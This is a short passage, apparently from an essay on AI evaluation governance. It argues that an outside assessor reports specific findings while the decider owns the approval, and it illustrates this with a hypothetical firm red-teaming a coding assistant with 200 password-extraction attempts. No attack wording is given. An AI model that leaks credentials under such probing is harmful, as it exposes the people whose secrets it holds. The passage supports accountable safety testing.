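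The assessor should report findings on specific claims and leave the approval to the decider. Suppose an outside firm tests the coding assistant for ten days before Haldane decides. Her record could read: "The firm tried 200 new tricks to extract passwords from snapshot 14, and none worked. It asked to read our staff's messages about the leak on snapshot 12. We refused, and I accept that gap." If passwords later leaked for the same reason as before, Haldane couldn't excuse her decision by citing the firm's clean result, because her own record would show that she had withheld the messages about the earlier leak.
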